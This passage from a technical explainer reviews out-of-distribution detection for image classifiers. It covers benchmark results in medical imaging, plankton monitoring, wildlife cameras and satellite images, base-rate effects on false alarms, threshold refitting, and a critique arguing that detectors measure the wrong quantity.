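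ViM avoids some of this. It finds the directions in which the training images' features hardly vary, measures how far a new image's features deviate in those directions, and turns the result into an extra logit for "none of the classes". Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that features work better in medicine because medical images vary less and the networks have few classes, though they leave the cause open. The number of classes may matter a good deal, because softmax in a two-class network depends only on the difference between two logits, which gives a detector little information.

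The method at the bottom of the table measures Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, and uses examples of familiar and unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. It separated one type of cancer almost perfectly when the slides also came from another scanner and institution, but did much worse on a type that shared the original scanner and institution. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore call its results potentially misleading. The method could help a hospital detect a new scanner, but it isn't a reliable way to detect a new disease.

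All the medical scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned each method on held-out images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for scoring. CIFAR experiments have long had the same problem.

Plankton monitoring gives a second test. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, took 92 categories of underwater images from Daya Bay in China and trained networks on 54 of them, including jellyfish that can block the cooling systems of power stations. Another 26 categories of rarer or less important plankton are near-OOD. The last 12, which include bubbles, particles and fragments of bodies, are far-OOD. (The far tests also include CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but a camera in a bay is unlikely to meet a school bus.)

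Han and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc methods and found ViM clearly the best, particularly on far-OOD images. They trained nine kinds of network and reported each method's result on the network where it performed best. A user couldn't choose a network that way without already having OOD images to test on, so the reported scores are higher than a user should expect.

ViM thus leads on plankton and, excluding the many-layer method, in medicine. On CIFAR-100, it is five points worse than softmax on the near sets but four points better on the far sets, at 81.70%. The CIFAR-100 results therefore give some sign of ViM's strength, but not in the near-OOD column, which looks most relevant to a new species of plankton.

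### Wildlife cameras and satellites

Noda and colleagues' benchmarks for vision-language models come closest to the reserve's problem. ImageNet-X divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar ones, splitting close relatives between the two groups. For example, the dalmatian is familiar and the Great Pyrenees is unfamiliar. Another benchmark uses photographs from wildlife cameras. Its familiar classes are 91 species, and its unfamiliar classes are 90 other species and pictures with no animal. A third uses satellite images of buildings and land, with 31 familiar and 31 unfamiliar types.

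These are AUROCs for four of the nine CLIP methods. "Usual sets" means ImageNet-1K against plants and animals, textures and miscellaneous objects. Most earlier papers report this test.

| Method | Usual sets | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 74.32 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 72.15 | 78.74 | 53.73 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 76.63 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
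| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 80.95 | 57.62 | 56.33 |

MCM is essentially softmax applied to CLIP. NegLabel adds a list of words for things outside the known classes, CoOp learns the wording of its prompts from 16 example images per class, and NegPrompt also learns "negative" prompts. NegPrompt is the best of the nine methods on ImageNet-X and the worst on the wildlife photographs. None of the nine scores above 56.44% on satellite images, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

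The wildlife results also go against the rule that a more accurate classifier is better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Without any training examples, CLIP named only 7.6% of the familiar animals correctly, yet MCM detected the unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 76%. The LoCoOp method raised the accuracy to 45%, but its AUROC was only 65.5%. Each of these two benchmarks relies on a single random division of the classes, so another division might change the order somewhat but is unlikely to close a gap of 20 points.

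### From small images to large ones

Even among everyday photographs, the ranking of methods can change with the scale of the task, most clearly for two post-hoc methods in Zhang and colleagues' results. Nearest-neighbour distance has the best near-OOD AUROC of any post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, at 90.64%, but on ImageNet-1K it gets 71.10%, five points below softmax. ASH, which removes weak activations, gets 75.27% on CIFAR-10, nearly 13 points below softmax, but on ImageNet-1K it leads the post-hoc methods on both the near sets (78.17%) and the far sets (95.74%).

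The ImageNet-1K tests use a larger network, ResNet-50, so the change could come from the network or the data. ImageNet-200 helps separate the two because it uses ResNet-18, as CIFAR-10 does. ASH is only one point behind softmax on the near sets for ImageNet-200, so most of its recovery seems to come from the data.

CIFAR-100 results predict near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K much better than CIFAR-10 results do. Across the 19 post-hoc methods with scores on all three datasets, the rank correlation with ImageNet-1K near-OOD results is about 0.69 for CIFAR-100 and 0.28 for CIFAR-10. Much of the 0.69 comes from five methods that do badly on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Among the other 14, the correlation is only about 0.29. CIFAR-100 is therefore much more useful for predicting which methods will do badly on ImageNet-1K than for predicting which of the others will do best.

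Methods that change the training seem to transfer less well. Logit normalisation is 4.3 points better than softmax on the CIFAR-10 near sets but 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-1K. The ImageNet-1K comparison may be unfair, since Zhang and colleagues didn't train every network from scratch, and they suspect that such methods need larger networks or longer training.

A setting can fail to transfer even when the method does. Park and colleagues divide each image's features **h** by a power of their length:

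**h̃** = **h** / ‖**h**‖^α

With α = 1, every feature vector ends up with length 1. With α = 0.2, a vector that was four times as long as another is still about three times as long. Park and colleagues applied this normalisation to ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, using the same kind of network on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, α = 1 raised the average AUROC from 89.31% to 92.10%. On ImageNet-200, it lowered the average from 88.13% to 62.34%. They explain that on more varied data, the length of the features helps to show whether an image is familiar, and full normalisation removes that information.

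Tuning α on CIFAR-10 would have made the ImageNet detector nearly useless. Park and colleagues choose α using only familiar images. They delete the logit of each image's true class and treat the result as an imitation of an unfamiliar image. They describe the results as close to the best achievable, which is true on ImageNet-200, but for FOLD-R on ImageNet-1K the automatic choice gives 83.85% instead of 88.04%.

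The ranking of post-hoc scores also depends on the kind of network. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, their two best post-hoc scores on ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. A ranking from ResNets is therefore poor evidence about which score to use with a deployed transformer.

They also compared three transformers of the same size on ImageNet-1K: one trained on ImageNet's labels, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels. For DINOv2, they trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet. DINOv2 beat the label-trained network in every detection test, near and far, with and without altered images, and also classified images more accurately. CLIP had a clear advantage only on the far sets. Only softmax and maximum logit worked with CLIP at the time, so its results cover only the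 simplest scores. Noda and colleagues later tested more specialised scores, and none was consistently best.

### When only one input in a hundred is new

Suppose now that the first three premises hold and the detector works in the reserve exactly as it did in the test. Of the next 10,000 photographs, 100 show a new species. The detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 100 × 0.5 = 50
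- false alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

The detector raises 545 alarms, of which 50 are correct. A ranger who checks them all will find a new animal in about one of every eleven pictures, and the detector will still have missed another 50 new animals.

This detector is decent by benchmark standards. If the scores of familiar and new images follow normal curves of equal width, catching 50% of new images at a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 88%, well above what softmax or energy scores achieve on CIFAR-100. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 80% would catch only 32 of the 100 new animals for the same 495 false alarms.

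AUROC can't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common new inputs are. The share of alarms that are right depends on it heavily:

| New inputs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 53% |

Benchmarks often contain at least as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones, so test results are a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in use. If new species make up 1% of the pictures and the reserve wants half of its alarms to be right, it has to cut the share of familiar-species pictures that are flagged from 5% to 0.5% while still catching half of the new animals. AUROC and FPR95 don't show whether the detector can do that.

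Without a detector, the reserve misses all 100 new animals. With one, it misses 50, and 495 of the 545 alarms lead to wasted checks. The detector is therefore worth using only if missing a new animal is at least 9.9 times as bad as checking a picture for nothing. A ranger looking for an invasive species might easily accept that ratio, but it might be unacceptable in a car that brakes for every alarm.

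Han and colleagues note that in plankton monitoring, valuable plankton images are rare and most of what the camera records is clutter, so they mainly want to keep nearly all of the plankton. They report the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% and 99% of the familiar ones.

AUROC also doesn't measure speed. Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some, including nearest-neighbour distance and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer than softmax. That would matter to a reserve whose cameras run on batteries.

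### Refitting the threshold and the temperature

A threshold set on a benchmark is unlikely to give the same false alarm rate elsewhere. Suppose the engineer sets it to flag 5% of familiar test images, and the scores follow a normal curve. If the reserve's pictures are a little murkier and their familiarity scores are half a standard deviation lower, the same threshold flags 12.6% of the familiar animals, raising the number of false alarms from 495 to about 1,250.

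An engineer can easily correct the threshold without examples of new species. The engineer collects pictures of familiar species from the reserve's cameras, scores them, and moves the threshold to the point that flags 5% of them. The resulting false alarm rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and about 2.2 with 100. The pictures should cover night and day and all seasons, or the threshold will fit only the conditions they show.

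The temperature needs refitting too, since one fitted to clean test photographs would probably leave the classifier overconfident in the rain. Refitting takes correctly labelled local images, which take more work to collect than the unlabelled scores that are enough for a threshold. If the detector uses softmax, the engineer has to fit the temperature before the threshold, because a new temperature changes every confidence.

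Both will go out of date, because a new camera, a change of season or a shift in which animals are common can alter the scores again. The engineer can detect the change only by checking a new sample from time to time.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* disputes the assumption behind all of this, that it makes sense to use a classifier for detection. According to the paper, softmax and related scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether an image's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from a new class, and training only on known classes doesn't require a network to learn the difference.

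The paper's simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The model was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with its features for cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

For larger networks, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using examples of both. Its remaining error should show how much information the features lack. Even with DINOv2's largest model, the oracle's error on a hard set of new classes was over 5%, and ordinary detectors did much worse. Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated a given unfamiliar set improved Mahalanobis distance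 by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped on one set hurt on others, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar input a deployed classifier will receive.

A detector that uses logit scores can also flag familiar classes as new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be unsure which label to give them. Logit scores separated these photographs of familiar classes from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

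The paper argues that the usual fixes face the same objection. The members of an ensemble come to agree when they have enough training data, but unfamiliar animals can still appear after the training set grows. Outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 network over 10% less accurate on altered images of its own classes. The researchers also trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, plus an explicit "other" class with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

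Bayes' rule shows what the right question would require. Let p(x) be the density of familiar images at x, q(x) the density of new ones, and π the share of inputs that are new. Then

P(new | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

Suppose that images are single numbers, that familiar ones follow a normal curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of inputs are new. If the new ones follow a normal curve around 2 with the same standard deviation, an input of exactly 2 has a 7% chance of being new. If their curve is centered on −2 instead, the chance is practically zero. The two cases differ only in q, the distribution of new images. Training a classifier on familiar images provides no information about q or about π, the share of inputs that are new.

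### What can be said in reply

The objection proves that no detector can be reliable against every kind of novelty, but a proxy can still be useful. Softmax confidence doesn't measure novelty, yet on CIFAR-100 it ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one about four times in five. A user who has some idea of what q looks like can do better. For example, a reserve that expects escaped livestock can collect pictures of cows and goats to train an "other" class, which did work in the experiment when the test images resembled the training ones.

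The paper also overstates what the oracle shows by treating its error as the minimum for every feature-based method. The oracle draws a flat boundary through the last layer's features, while nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance can draw curved boundaries, and other methods use earlier layers. The many-layer Mahalanobis detector shows that early layers can carry a strong signal, although in medicine that signal mostly reflected scanner differences. The paper itself accepts that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' DINOv2 results.

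Small benchmarks are also useful as first tests because they take little compute, are repeatable, and are good at exposing faults. The paper that calls the whole enterprise misguided uses a handful of CIFAR classes to make two of its clearest points. If a method can't tell dogs from cats in that setting, its inventor should know about the weakness before spending weeks on ImageNet.

Using the same test to rule methods out is risky. Of the 19 post-hoc methods, ViM ranks 14th on the CIFAR-100 near sets and plain Mahalanobis distance ranks 17th. A team that tried only the top ten at a hospital would have dropped both, though they are among the four best methods on the medical benchmarks. Keeping at least one method that uses logits and one that uses distances would take little extra work, and a few hundred labelled images from the hospital's own scanners would be a better basis for choosing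 between them.
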